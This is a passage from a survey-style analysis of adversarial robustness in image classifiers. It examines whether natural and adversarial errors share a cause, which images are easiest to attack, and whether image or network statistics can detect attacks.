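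For noisy images, a theorem establishes part of the relation. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows, and all five networks were already close to this limit. The theorem doesn't cover the original image, so for ordinary attacks the argument rests on the experiments. The error region could in principle form a distant shell around the original image, which noise would reach but a small perturbation would not.

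### Fixing one kind of error

If noise errors and adversarial errors have the same cause, then training that reduces one should reduce the other, and it mostly did. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training on mild noise raised it to 81.2%. Training on noise also gave some protection against attacks, though less than adversarial training. Several published defences that later attacks had broken did not help with noise either, so Ford and colleagues recommend noise as an easy check on any new defence.

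However, the exceptions are large. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe contrast reduction and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest fog. An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits resisted small perturbations but got only 78.2% right in strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round pixels to black or white, which erases small changes and makes its decision boundary far from flat. Training can therefore make a network less sensitive to some image changes and more sensitive to others.

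A photograph with added Gaussian noise is a modified image, so its misclassification is not a natural error as defined here. Ford and colleagues connect adversarial attacks to errors on such corrupted images, and they point out that this connection is compatible with adversarial training making a network worse on clean images.

### Errors on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* whether attacks find the errors that a network makes on natural images. Such images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers picture this part as a surface with few dimensions, called the manifold. Moving along the manifold changes an image in ways that occur naturally, such as tilting a letter or thickening its strokes, while moving off it produces images that a pen or camera would not.

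Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues built a data set, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated within fixed limits. Every possible image comes from a known font, letter and transformation, so the manifold is known exactly. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they approximated the manifold with generative networks, one per class. In each network, an encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image.

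A regular attack changes an image's pixels, while the on-manifold attack changes the short list of numbers from which the decoder generates the image, each by at most 0.3. The new image must still belong to its original class, and using a separate decoder for each class is meant to ensure this. The on-manifold attack made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, while the regular perturbations looked like noise.

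Regular adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to an attacked image was nearly always the original image, so the perturbation had hardly moved it along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern on EMNIST, where they estimated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

They then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. This link was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic. The link is partly true by definition, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image that could have appeared in the test set.

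The regular attack succeeded about as often on networks with low test error as on those with high test error, except among adversarially trained networks. Its L-infinity budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, large enough that a ceiling effect could have hidden some improvement. But on CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size and reached the same conclusion.

Training on on-manifold adversarial examples lowered test error, especially with few training images, though the benefit was smaller on Fashion-MNIST. Training on regular adversarial examples made networks more robust, but they needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues suggest this is because the network has to learn noise-like patterns in addition to the task itself.

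The one-cause view holds for attacks that stay on the manifold of natural images, but these are rare in practice. Regular attacks exploit errors off the manifold, where natural images don't occur. Gaussian noise also moves images off the manifold, which would explain why Ford and colleagues found such a close link between noise and attacks. However, the manifold experiments used small, simple images, and nobody has an exact manifold for photographs.

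### Photographs that fool classifiers without an attack

Some unmodified photographs fool classifiers about as reliably as attacks do. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. (An earlier paper, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), used a similar name for something narrower, a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct.)

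"Natural Adversarial Examples" builds its test set from downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. It discards a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 networks labels any of ten crops correctly or gives the right class more than 15% confidence. It then limits how often each type of misclassification can appear and uses hand selection to keep clear, single-class images. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filter and 80 ended up in the test set.

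People label these images with an estimated accuracy of about 90%. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, scored about 2%, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues report that networks relied on colour and texture, and on backgrounds that usually accompany an object, such as a feeder for a hummingbird. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

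ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, which makes it hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from the photographs themselves. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on the standard test and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Weaker networks scored near chance, while stronger ones improved rapidly. The difficulty of ImageNet-A therefore partly reflects the limits of ResNet-50. Other networks fail on the same images, so the weakness is not unique to ResNet-50, but filtering with a different network would have produced a different set of "hard" photographs.

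### Hard content or bad framing

A photograph may also be hard only because the classifier sees it at the wrong scale. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each image to 36 sizes and cropped each of these at nine positions, which gave 324 versions. They counted an image as classifiable if the network labelled at least one version correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50's score on the standard ImageNet test rose from 75.75% to 96.78%.

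The same measure means little on ImageNet-A because it allows 324 tries at 200 classes. Taesiri and colleagues put random guessing at 100%, while ResNet-50 scored 66.68%. With only the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50 scored 55.68%, compared with 18% for guessing, which is better evidence that framing matters.

A test with one try per image is more convincing. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the images had been selected for being misclassified by this type of network at the usual framing. Selection can't explain all of it, though, since the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a transformer that wasn't used in the selection, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%. In the photographs that zooming corrected, the network could recognise the object but had failed because of its small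 size or its surroundings. Zooming changes both, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

Most of the failures remained, however. Every ImageNet-trained network misclassified the same 0.39% of the standard ImageNet images at every zoom setting. Taesiri and colleagues sorted these images into four groups: images with too little information (dark, blurred or hidden objects), objects in rare forms or poses, illusions, and scenes with many objects. Only the last group is complex in the sense of having many objects, and its errors arose partly because the accepted labels left out some of them.

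They then built ImageNet-Hard from images that the vision-language model CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 versions. Removing faulty and ambiguous cases left 10,980 images. The best classifier they tested in 2023, EfficientNet-L2 with 800 × 800 input, scored 39.00% on these images and 88.40% on ImageNet. They estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong, so even a perfect classifier would probably score only about 85%. The collection also includes sketches and photographs with artificial noise, fog and blur, so not all of its images are natural.

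### Robustness to attacks and accuracy on hard photographs

If natural and adversarial errors had one cause, networks that resist attacks should do better on naturally hard images. Hendrycks and colleagues found no sign of this on ImageNet-A, where an adversarially trained network scored 1.68% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. But this test is weak because the difference is about 37 images out of 7,500, and the filter used to build the dataset had pushed the accuracy of every ResNet-50 close to zero.

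Taori and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers first estimated how well an ordinary model of a given standard accuracy should do on each new set of images. They called the amount by which a model exceeds that estimate its effective robustness. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, at best weakly predicted robustness on unmodified images from new sources.

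Video was a partial exception. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same to people, so the differences between them are a natural counterpart to small perturbations. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame near a given one. Adversarially trained models beat the estimate by 6.7 percentage points on average on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the two sets than the same network without such training, because they had lost so much accuracy overall. Resistance to attacks seems to carry over to small natural changes, but not to new scenes and objects.

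Larger and more varied training data helped most consistently with natural images. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) tested whether such data also protects against attacks, using networks trained on about a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 6% of the largest pixel value, or about 15 brightness levels for an image that uses the full range.

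| Training images and network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 10-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.3% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instagram, same network | 82.2% | 45.4% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| Instagram, largest network | 85.4% | 61.0% | 29.7% | 0.0% |

With ten attack steps, the results seemed to confirm Ford and colleagues' prediction that the two kinds of robustness improve together, but with 50 steps, the protection disappeared. An adversarially trained network Orhan cites for comparison kept 47.9% accuracy under 50 steps, though it classified only 65.3% of clean images correctly.

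The extra data removed a large share of the natural errors on ImageNet-A but left the networks with no defence against a strong attack. This counts against a single cause, but it doesn't contradict the noise-distance formula. On a 224 × 224 image, Orhan's budget allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 23, roughly 100 times the 0.23 in the half-space example, so a network could have tripled its margins and still scored zero. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each network would show whether the margins grew.

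*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a newer comparison of 326 models, points the same way. It divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so that models would not look more robust just because they were more accurate on clean images. Training on a larger data set improved nearly every quality measured, but it made transformers less robust to attacks.

Adversarial training improved relative accuracy on images from other domains: artistic renditions, sketches, restyled photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes. This may not be evidence of a shared cause, because adversarial training also made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture. That change would help with a silhouette even if it didn't help with a small bird in a cluttered photograph.

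## Whether complex images are easier or harder to attack

The same attack with the same budget makes a classifier mislabel some images after a tiny change and leaves others correctly labelled. In a test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, images with small, weakly textured objects were the easiest to attack. This is nearly the reverse of what one might expect, since busy, high-entropy images contain more features that compete with the true label. At least one other experiment suggests that more complex images are easier to attack. Something other than complexity could explain either result.

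### Random samples and fragile images

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well attacks transfer among seven ImageNet classifiers (five convolutional networks and two transformers). They used only the 19,025 validation images (38% of the total) that all seven classified correctly, so the perturbation caused every misclassification they counted. Their three attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, a large limit, and they kept the smallest perturbation that worked.

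They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images, a common sample size in this field. For the same attack and pair of networks, the transfer success rate varied by up to 12.5 percentage points across samples.

This gap would be about as large if the attack were equally likely to succeed on every image, so it doesn't show that some images are easier to attack than others. A success rate near 50% in a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest rates among 10,000 such samples typically differ by nearly 12 points, though two samples picked at random would usually differ by only about 2.

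Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to every image or changed its contrast, within the same L-infinity limit as the attacks. They called an image fragile if at least one of these changes altered the label that at least one network gave it. About half of the images, 9,615, were fragile. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 by projected gradient descent made VGG-16 misclassify 51% of the fragile images and 15% of the rest.

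Part of this difference arises because noise alone changes the label on some fragile images. Gaussian noise changed VGG-16's label on 11% of all the images, which is about 22% of the fragile group and, by definition, none of the other group. If the attack also changed the label on all of these, it did so on about 37% of the remaining fragile images, still well above 15%.

Ozbulak and colleagues found that images whose perturbations transferred more often also needed smaller perturbations, with a correlation of −0.67 for the L2 norm. Both tendencies were stronger when the network's two highest probabilities were close. The most easily attacked images thus seem to be those already near a decision boundary. The researchers did not measure complexity, so their results can't show what kind of content puts an image near a boundary. Their filter also removed 62% of the validation set, probably including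 many cluttered and ambiguous images.

### Robust images and their texture

Pestana and colleagues looked for images that resist attack. They took the photographs that all three of their networks labelled correctly and attacked each one on every network using projected gradient descent, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 brightness levels). Only 15,554 photographs, or 3.6%, kept their correct label on all three networks.

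These photographs were also harder to attack on VGG-16, which was not used to select them. At the same budget, VGG-16 kept about 54% accuracy on them, compared with less than 1% on random ImageNet images. Pestana and colleagues also call the robust photographs "defense-friendly" because simple defences restore their labels more often. At a budget of 0.04, cleaning the brightness channel before classification raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.5% to 79.2% on robust photographs, but only from 0% to 6% on non-robust ones.

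To test whether texture distinguishes the two groups, the researchers computed their six co-occurrence features at four angles and three pixel distances, giving 72 numbers per image. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) used these numbers to sort images into robust and non-robust with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks given the full colour images reached up to 88.6%. Texture statistics therefore contain a good deal of information about robustness, but not all of it.

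The most useful feature was dissimilarity, Σ P(i, j)|i − j|, which at a distance of one pixel is the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. Non-robust images tended to have higher dissimilarity, so by this measure, photographs with texture over the whole image are easier to attack.

However, the random forest may have learned to recognise classes. The robust photographs came from only 604 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and half of these classes contributed seven photographs or fewer. The researchers drew the non-robust photographs at random, without matching them by class. If the robust group contained many photographs of one smooth-looking kind of object, the forest could use low dissimilarity to recognise that kind of object, whether or not texture affects robustness. Comparing robust and non-robust photographs of the same class would remove this problem.

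The non-robust group may also have included images that the models misclassified without any attack. In one of the non-robust sets that Pestana and colleagues tested, DenseNet-121 labelled only 87.5% of the unmodified images correctly, compared with 99.2% in the matching robust set. If the texture experiment used similar images, its features partly predict which images are hard to classify even without an attack.

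Pestana and colleagues also warn against using the gap between a network's two highest logits as a sign of robustness, because many non-robust images had a larger gap than robust ones. This seems to contradict Ozbulak and colleagues, whose probability ratio equals e raised to minus the logit gap. But the correlations Ozbulak and colleagues found were only moderate, about 0.6 in magnitude, so a confident prediction is some evidence of a large margin, but there can be many exceptions.

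### Predicting attackability with other models

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, define an image's attackability for a given model as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. They call an image attackable if this size is below one threshold and robust if it is above a second, much higher one. For the fast gradient sign method, they set the thresholds at L-infinity sizes of 0.05 and 0.39.

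They wanted to predict attackability for a model without attacking it. Their method has four steps:

1. Attack a set of images on three available networks and record the smallest successful perturbation for each image and network.
2. Take each network's encoding of the image, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a label.
3. Train a small detector on each network's encodings to predict whether an image is attackable. Train others in the same way for robust images.
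4. Average the three detectors' probabilities for each new image.

Raina and Gales tested this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They left a fourth network, a wide ResNet, out of training. The table covers images that are attackable, or robust, on all four networks. It gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are actually attackable (or robust) with the share of all attackable (or robust) images that the method flags. The comparison methods use the networks' confidence in their predictions.

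| Images to find | Confidence of fourth network | Confidence of other three | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The detectors were much better than confidence at finding robust images but hardly better at finding attackable ones. The high scores for attackable images are also weak evidence by themselves that the detectors work, because if 71% of the CIFAR-100 images were attackable, a method that flagged every image as attackable would score 0.83.

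The ranking of images by perturbation size depended less on the attack than on the network. On each network, the ranking under the fast gradient sign method had a rank correlation of at least 0.82 with the ranking under each of five other attacks. All the methods were poor at finding images that were attackable on the fourth network but not on all of the other three, with F1 scores of at most 0.27. An image's attackability thus carries over only partly from one network to another.

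The definition counts any change of prediction, including one that corrects a natural error. On CIFAR-100, the four networks misclassified between 17% and 28% of unmodified images. Some attackable images may therefore be ones that a network had already misclassified with low confidence.

### Object Texture Intensity

The detectors rely on trained classifiers and don't identify any visible property that makes an image attackable. *OTI* instead proposes Object Texture Intensity, which ranks images by the texture of their main object without consulting a classifier:

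OTI(x) = ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁ / (C × H × W)

Here f ∗ x is the response of the Sobel edge filter at every pixel. The mask object(x) is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it (⊙) removes the background. The numerator sums the remaining absolute responses. The denominator is the number of values in the whole image (colour channels times height times width), so extra pixels alone don't raise the score. A low score means the object is small, weakly textured or both, and the measure ranks such images as the most attackable.

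The mask comes from a saliency detector, a network trained to find the most prominent object in an image. The researchers chose it because the labelled object in an ImageNet photograph is usually the one that stands out most. When it isn't, the score measures the wrong part of the image.

The idea came from comparing photographs within a class. Harps were typically larger in the frame in photographs that resisted an attack than in those that did not. Low-contrast underwater photographs of sturgeons were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above water.

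For the main test, the researchers ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and selected the 10% with the lowest scores. They computed perturbations on surrogate networks and tested them on other networks. The table shows how much higher the success rate was than for a random sample, averaged over attacks and target networks.

| Attack | L-infinity budget | Gain over random images |
|---|---|---|
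| Untargeted, one surrogate | 10/255 | 13.39 points |
| Untargeted, several surrogates | 10/255 | 13.55 points |
| On adversarially trained networks | Not stated | 12.24 points |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 6.79 points |

The gains come from a single run of each experiment, but they cover many attacks and both convolutional networks and transformers. They are the opposite of what the high-entropy hypothesis predicts, at least for texture on the object, though the experiments don't test entropy itself.

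The researchers also tested object area and whole-image texture separately. Selecting images by object area generally worked better than selecting them by texture, and Object Texture Intensity worked better than either. All three did better than random selection. Much of the ranking's effectiveness comes from object area, which is not complexity in the usual sense.

The results for whole-image texture conflict with those of Pestana and colleagues. Both groups measured brightness differences between nearby pixels, but strong texture was associated with robust images in one experiment and non-robust images in the other. The experiments used different image sets, attacks and budgets. Pestana and colleagues also compared a rare group of very robust photographs with the rest, while *OTI* concentrates on the most vulnerable tenth, and the relationship between texture and robustness could differ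 between these two extremes.

### Errors that existed before the attack

The *OTI* experiments define the success rate as the fraction of selected images for which M(A(x)) ≠ y, where A(x) is the attacked image, M is the target network and y is the true label. An image that the network already misclassified before the attack therefore counts as a success if it is still misclassified afterwards. The paper does not mention removing such images, so unless the code does, they contribute to the success rates.

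Natural errors would contribute to the gain only if low-scoring images had more of them than randomly chosen images, which is likely. The researchers say small objects and weak textures make images difficult to classify, and Taesiri and colleagues corrected some misclassified photographs just by zooming in.

Suppose the attack breaks the same share s of correctly classified images in both groups and leaves the natural errors wrong. The apparent gain is then

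(natural error rate of selected images − natural error rate of random images) × (1 − s)

If s is 50%, natural error would have to differ by about 27 points to explain the full 13.39 points, which seems too much for it to be the whole explanation.

The gain on adversarially trained networks is more doubtful. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 probably cause few misclassifications on these networks. If s were 10%, a difference of 13.6 points in natural error would produce the whole 12.24-point gain.

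The targeted result is the hardest to explain by natural errors. If an attack succeeds only when the model predicts the label the attacker chose, an ordinary mistake will almost never count as a success, yet low-scoring images gave a gain of 6.79 points. However, the paper gives no separate formula for targeted attacks, and its general formula would count any wrong label.

In a further test on 1,000 images, attacks that repeatedly query the target network needed smaller perturbations for low-scoring images. This suggests that these images have a smaller margin, but the same problem could affect this result, because an image that the network already misclassifies needs no perturbation. Repeating the experiments on images that the network initially classifies correctly, with a fresh random sample from the same set, would show how much of each gain is real.

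### Object size, contrast and class

Object Texture Intensity equals the share of the image that the object covers, multiplied by the average filter response on the object. A large white refrigerator that covers 40% of the image with an average response of 0.05 would score 0.02, and so would a small striped fish that covers 5% with an average response of 0.4. The score alone therefore can't show whether an attack succeeded because the object was small or because it was smooth.

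Contrast complicates the texture explanation. Halving an image's contrast halves the edge filter's response, even though every edge stays in place. Lowering contrast also makes the same perturbation larger relative to the object, as with Kunhardt and colleagues' blended digits. The murky sturgeon photographs may have been easy to attack because the fish was faint, not because it had little texture.

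The saliency detector could introduce another link. If it has trouble finding a faint or partly hidden object, it may mark only a small region, and the score will be low. A low score would then partly reflect one neural network's difficulty recognising the object, so it would be less surprising if other networks had difficulty too.

The ranking also mixes all 1,000 classes. For example, insect photographs might tend to have small objects, and insects might be easy to attack because ImageNet contains many similar insect classes. Selecting images with low scores would then pick out insects and raise the success rate even if object size had no effect within any class. The harp and sturgeon examples suggest that size and contrast matter within classes too, but they are not a systematic test.

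To isolate texture, a researcher could compare images of the same class that the model classifies correctly before the attack and whose objects have the same area and contrast. To vary area without changing the class, the researcher could paste the same object into the same background at several sizes. Resizing also alters fine texture, so the pasted objects would need to be matched for it too.

### Smaller margins or masking

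*OTI* offers two explanations for why these images are easier to attack. One is that they have smaller margins. Shrinking an object or blurring its texture removes information that identifies it, which moves the image closer to the decision boundary.

In an attack on a known network, attackable images have small margins almost by definition, so the substantive claim is that small size and weak texture cause those small margins. Ozbulak and colleagues' results fit the general idea, since the images on which attacks transferred best were also sensitive to noise and had other labels scoring close to the top one. The smaller perturbations in the query-based test fit too, although natural errors complicate that result. Neither result separates the effect of texture from that of contrast or size.

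The other explanation is masking. Adversarial perturbations tend to have much of their energy in the frequency bands of fine and medium detail, which also contain object texture. A strongly textured object already produces a large response in these bands, so the same perturbation may change the network's overall response less than it would on a smooth object.

Texture clearly masks perturbations for people, but it doesn't necessarily hide them from a network, as Göpfert and colleagues' umbrella photograph showed. In a white-box attack, the gradient already reflects the texture, and the attacker can adjust the perturbation until it works. Masking is more plausible when the perturbation isn't tailored to the target network, as in the transfer attacks that *OTI* mainly used, or to the image, as with universal perturbations.

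Two experiments could help separate the masking and margin explanations. The first would add fine grain that doesn't help identify the object. If masking matters, the grain should still protect the object from attack. If only the margin matters, the grain should not help and might make the image harder to recognise. The second would restrict the attack to coarse, low-frequency changes, which fine texture should do little to mask. The *OTI* experiments include neither test, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

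### Image frequency and universal perturbations

Universal perturbations provide the best evidence for masking. The survey *It Is All About Data* reports that Zhang and colleagues found that high frequencies dominate successful universal perturbations. Images with more low-frequency content changed more distinctly under these perturbations and were more susceptible to them. Smooth images were thus easier to attack even though the attacker had not adapted the perturbation to their smoothness. However, smooth images could also differ from detailed ones in margin, object size or class.

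However, other results in the survey show that convolutional networks tend to have smaller margins against low-frequency changes than against high-frequency ones, so an attacker could use coarser changes and avoid the bands where an object has strong texture. Adversarial training makes networks rely more on low-frequency content and gives them much larger margins against high-frequency changes. If masking of high-frequency perturbations were the main reason for the *OTI* results, one might expect a much smaller gain on adversarially trained networks. The reported gain is almost as large as on ordinary networks, though natural errors may account for much of it.

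*T-MLA* reports a direct measurement of how entropy relates to vulnerability, but for networks that compress images, not for classifiers. An attack on these networks succeeds by degrading the reconstructed image. Images with lower average local entropy lost more visual quality, with a correlation of −0.579 on the Kodak set of 24 professional photographs and −0.241 on two sets of more varied images. Squaring these correlations shows that entropy accounts for about 34% and 6% of the variation in damage.

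The result for the varied sets is even weaker, because the researchers excluded 10% of the images, those with low entropy and little damage, to match Kodak's range of complexity and leave out trivial images. Simple images that resist the attack count against the claimed relationship, so removing them makes the correlation look stronger. Even a sound result for compression would not apply directly to classification, since a network can lose visual detail without changing a label.

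### Object texture and background clutter

Texture could make an image harder to attack when it is on the object and easier when it is in the background. A zebra's stripes are evidence for the label "zebra". Without them, the animal looks much more like a horse, so the attacker has less evidence to overcome. A fence and a crowd behind the zebra are evidence for other labels, and an attack can strengthen that evidence until the model chooses one of them.

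A measure taken over the whole image adds the two together. Suppose the object covers 30% of each of two photographs:

| | Average texture, object | Average texture, background | Average texture, whole image | Object Texture Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured object, plain background | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Plain object, busy background | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.015 |

Whole-image texture doesn't distinguish these two photographs, although Object Texture Intensity is eight times as high for one as for the other. In a collection where the backgrounds vary most, whole-image texture would mainly measure clutter, and high values might correlate with easier attacks, whereas they might correlate with resistance if the objects vary most. This could explain why Pestana and colleagues found the opposite relationship from the *OTI* experiments, but neither group tested this explanation.

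In the *OTI* comparison of measures, removing the background from the texture measure improved the ranking, which suggests that background texture does not protect an image as object texture seems to. It may have no effect or may make the attack easier. Subtracting Object Texture Intensity from whole-image texture intensity gives the background's share, and both numbers are already available for the 50,000 images. A researcher could group images with similar object texture and object area and check whether attacks succeed more often on those with busier backgrounds.

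Attackers can exploit even a plain background. *It Is All About Data* reports that classifiers first trained on natural photographs are less robust when used on medical images, which are relatively simple. The survey describes a proposed explanation, that these networks overfit to noise outside the diseased area and become sensitive to perturbations there. An experiment that varied only clutter would miss this weakness unless it also recorded where in each image the successful perturbation had its effect.

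## Whether image statistics can show why one prediction failed

Most of the experiments so far compare an attacked image with its clean original. Someone investigating a single failure, such as one wrong label in the log of a deployed classifier, may have only the misclassified image. Its statistics may be unusual because a perturbation changed them or because the image is busy, and without the original, the investigator can't tell what is normal for that picture.

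### Entropy of the image

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, argue that an adversarial perturbation adds information that is irrelevant to the label and that the network never learned to ignore. If so, attacked images should be more complex than clean ones. They tested this with two entropy estimates and with file sizes before and after heavy JPEG compression, and every average rose under every attack. The table gives one of the entropy estimates, in bits, and the compressed size, in bytes. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

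| Images | MNIST, entropy | MNIST, size | CIFAR-10, entropy | CIFAR-10, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.741 | 431.4 | 9.595 | 741.4 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 2.488 | 503.5 | 9.937 | 872.4 |
| DeepFool | 4.844 | 510.4 | 9.675 | 743.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.094 | 437.3 | 9.621 | 741.6 |

MNIST digits have a flat black background, so almost any change adds new pixel values. CIFAR-10 photographs already contain many different values, and the two attacks that minimise the perturbation barely change the averages for these images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, adds 0.2 bytes to an average compressed size of 741 bytes.

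A rise in the average doesn't mean the change can be detected in a single image. The photographs in *T-MLA* have average local entropies between 0.4 and 0.78 of the 8-bit maximum, or about 3.2 to 6.2 bits. Local entropy is a different measure, but if clean photographs differ by as much as 3 bits, a rise of 0.03 bits will not stand out in any one of them. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats detecting a group difference and detecting individual examples as separate problems. It first establishes that adversarial examples as a group differ statistically from clean images, then trains a classifier with an extra "outlier" class to find individual ones.

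Wang, Friedland and colleagues found that ordinary Gaussian noise also raised image complexity and caused errors, so high entropy can't show whether a change was adversarial or just noise. They suggest using complexity only as a first filter and give no detection rate for it.

Entropy may be more useful against adversarial patches, which concentrate the change in one place. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a test on 3,334 ImageNet photographs, each with zero, one, two or four patches. The researchers slid a window over each image and counted the regions with entropy above a threshold. The counts separated clean from patched images at some thresholds but not at others. An attacker who uses a small perturbation instead of a patch can also concentrate the change in busy regions, where Göpfert and colleagues found that people have more trouble seeing it.

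### Entropy of the network's response

An attack has to change what happens inside the network, even if it barely changes the picture. Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022), in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, therefore measured the entropy of the network's response instead of the image. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations in the last convolutional layer.
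2. Trace these activations back to the pixels, which produces a map that is bright where the image contributed to the response.
3. Compute the entropy of each 3 × 3 patch of the map and average the results.
4. Flag the image if the average is above a threshold.

The maps of attacked images were broader, as if the network had responded to more of the scene. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images detected 91.7% to 95.4% of attacked ones, depending on which of five attacks was used. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean images detected 95.1% to 97.4%. The fast gradient sign method was the easiest attack to detect, and an attack that changes a single pixel was the hardest.

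These false-alarm rates also limit how many natural errors the detector could have flagged. If VGG-19 misclassified about a quarter of the clean images, as ResNet-50 did, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that the detector flagged at most 4% of these errors, and a 5% rate at most 20%. A broad response would then be fairly specific to attacks. However, none of the five attacks was designed to keep the response narrow, and the rates for clean images combine plain and cluttered scenes, which may have quite different maps.

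### Likelihoods and input complexity

Another approach estimates how probable the whole image is. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN, a generative network, on clean CIFAR-10 images. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual values gives the image's likelihood. The researchers express this likelihood in bits per pixel value, with more bits for a less likely image.

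A new image's p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of training images and T is the number of those that are no more likely than the new image. If T is 499 and N is 50,000, the p-value is about 0.01. Attacked images tended to have low p-values, most clearly when the perturbation was large. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations were harder to detect.

The same score also changes sharply when images are altered without an attack. A threshold of 4.5 bits flags 175 of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images. After Song and colleagues changed every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8 brightness levels, the same threshold flagged 9,874. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. If all the natural errors persisted, they made up 8.0 of the 12.7 percentage points of error on the noisy images, and random noise caused the other 4.7. None of these errors came from an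 attack, so a low likelihood does not prove that one occurred.

The 175 clean images may simply be visually complex. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured complexity by compressed file size and compared it with likelihood on 12 image collections. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was below −0.9 with every compressor they tried, so ranking the images from smallest to largest file would nearly match ranking them from highest to lowest likelihood. They also averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks, which simplifies it without adding content, and the likelihood rose at each step.

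This bias makes simple images look too normal. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, and plain single-colour images a higher one still. Serrà and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the compressed size L(x) from the bits that the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms of S are in bits per pixel value, and a higher S means a more unusual image. Suppose a plain image needs 2.0 bits under the model and 3.0 under the compressor, while a busy one needs 4.6 and 5.6. A likelihood threshold of 4.5 bits flags only the busy image, although both have an S of −1. An unfamiliar image that needs 3.5 bits under each has a higher S, 0, even though the model gives it a bit count between those of the other two.

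They measured the improvement with the AUROC, the chance that a random image from another collection scores as more unusual than a random training image. With a PixelCNN-type model, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.929 for house numbers and from 0.599 to 0.870 for traffic signs. For CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

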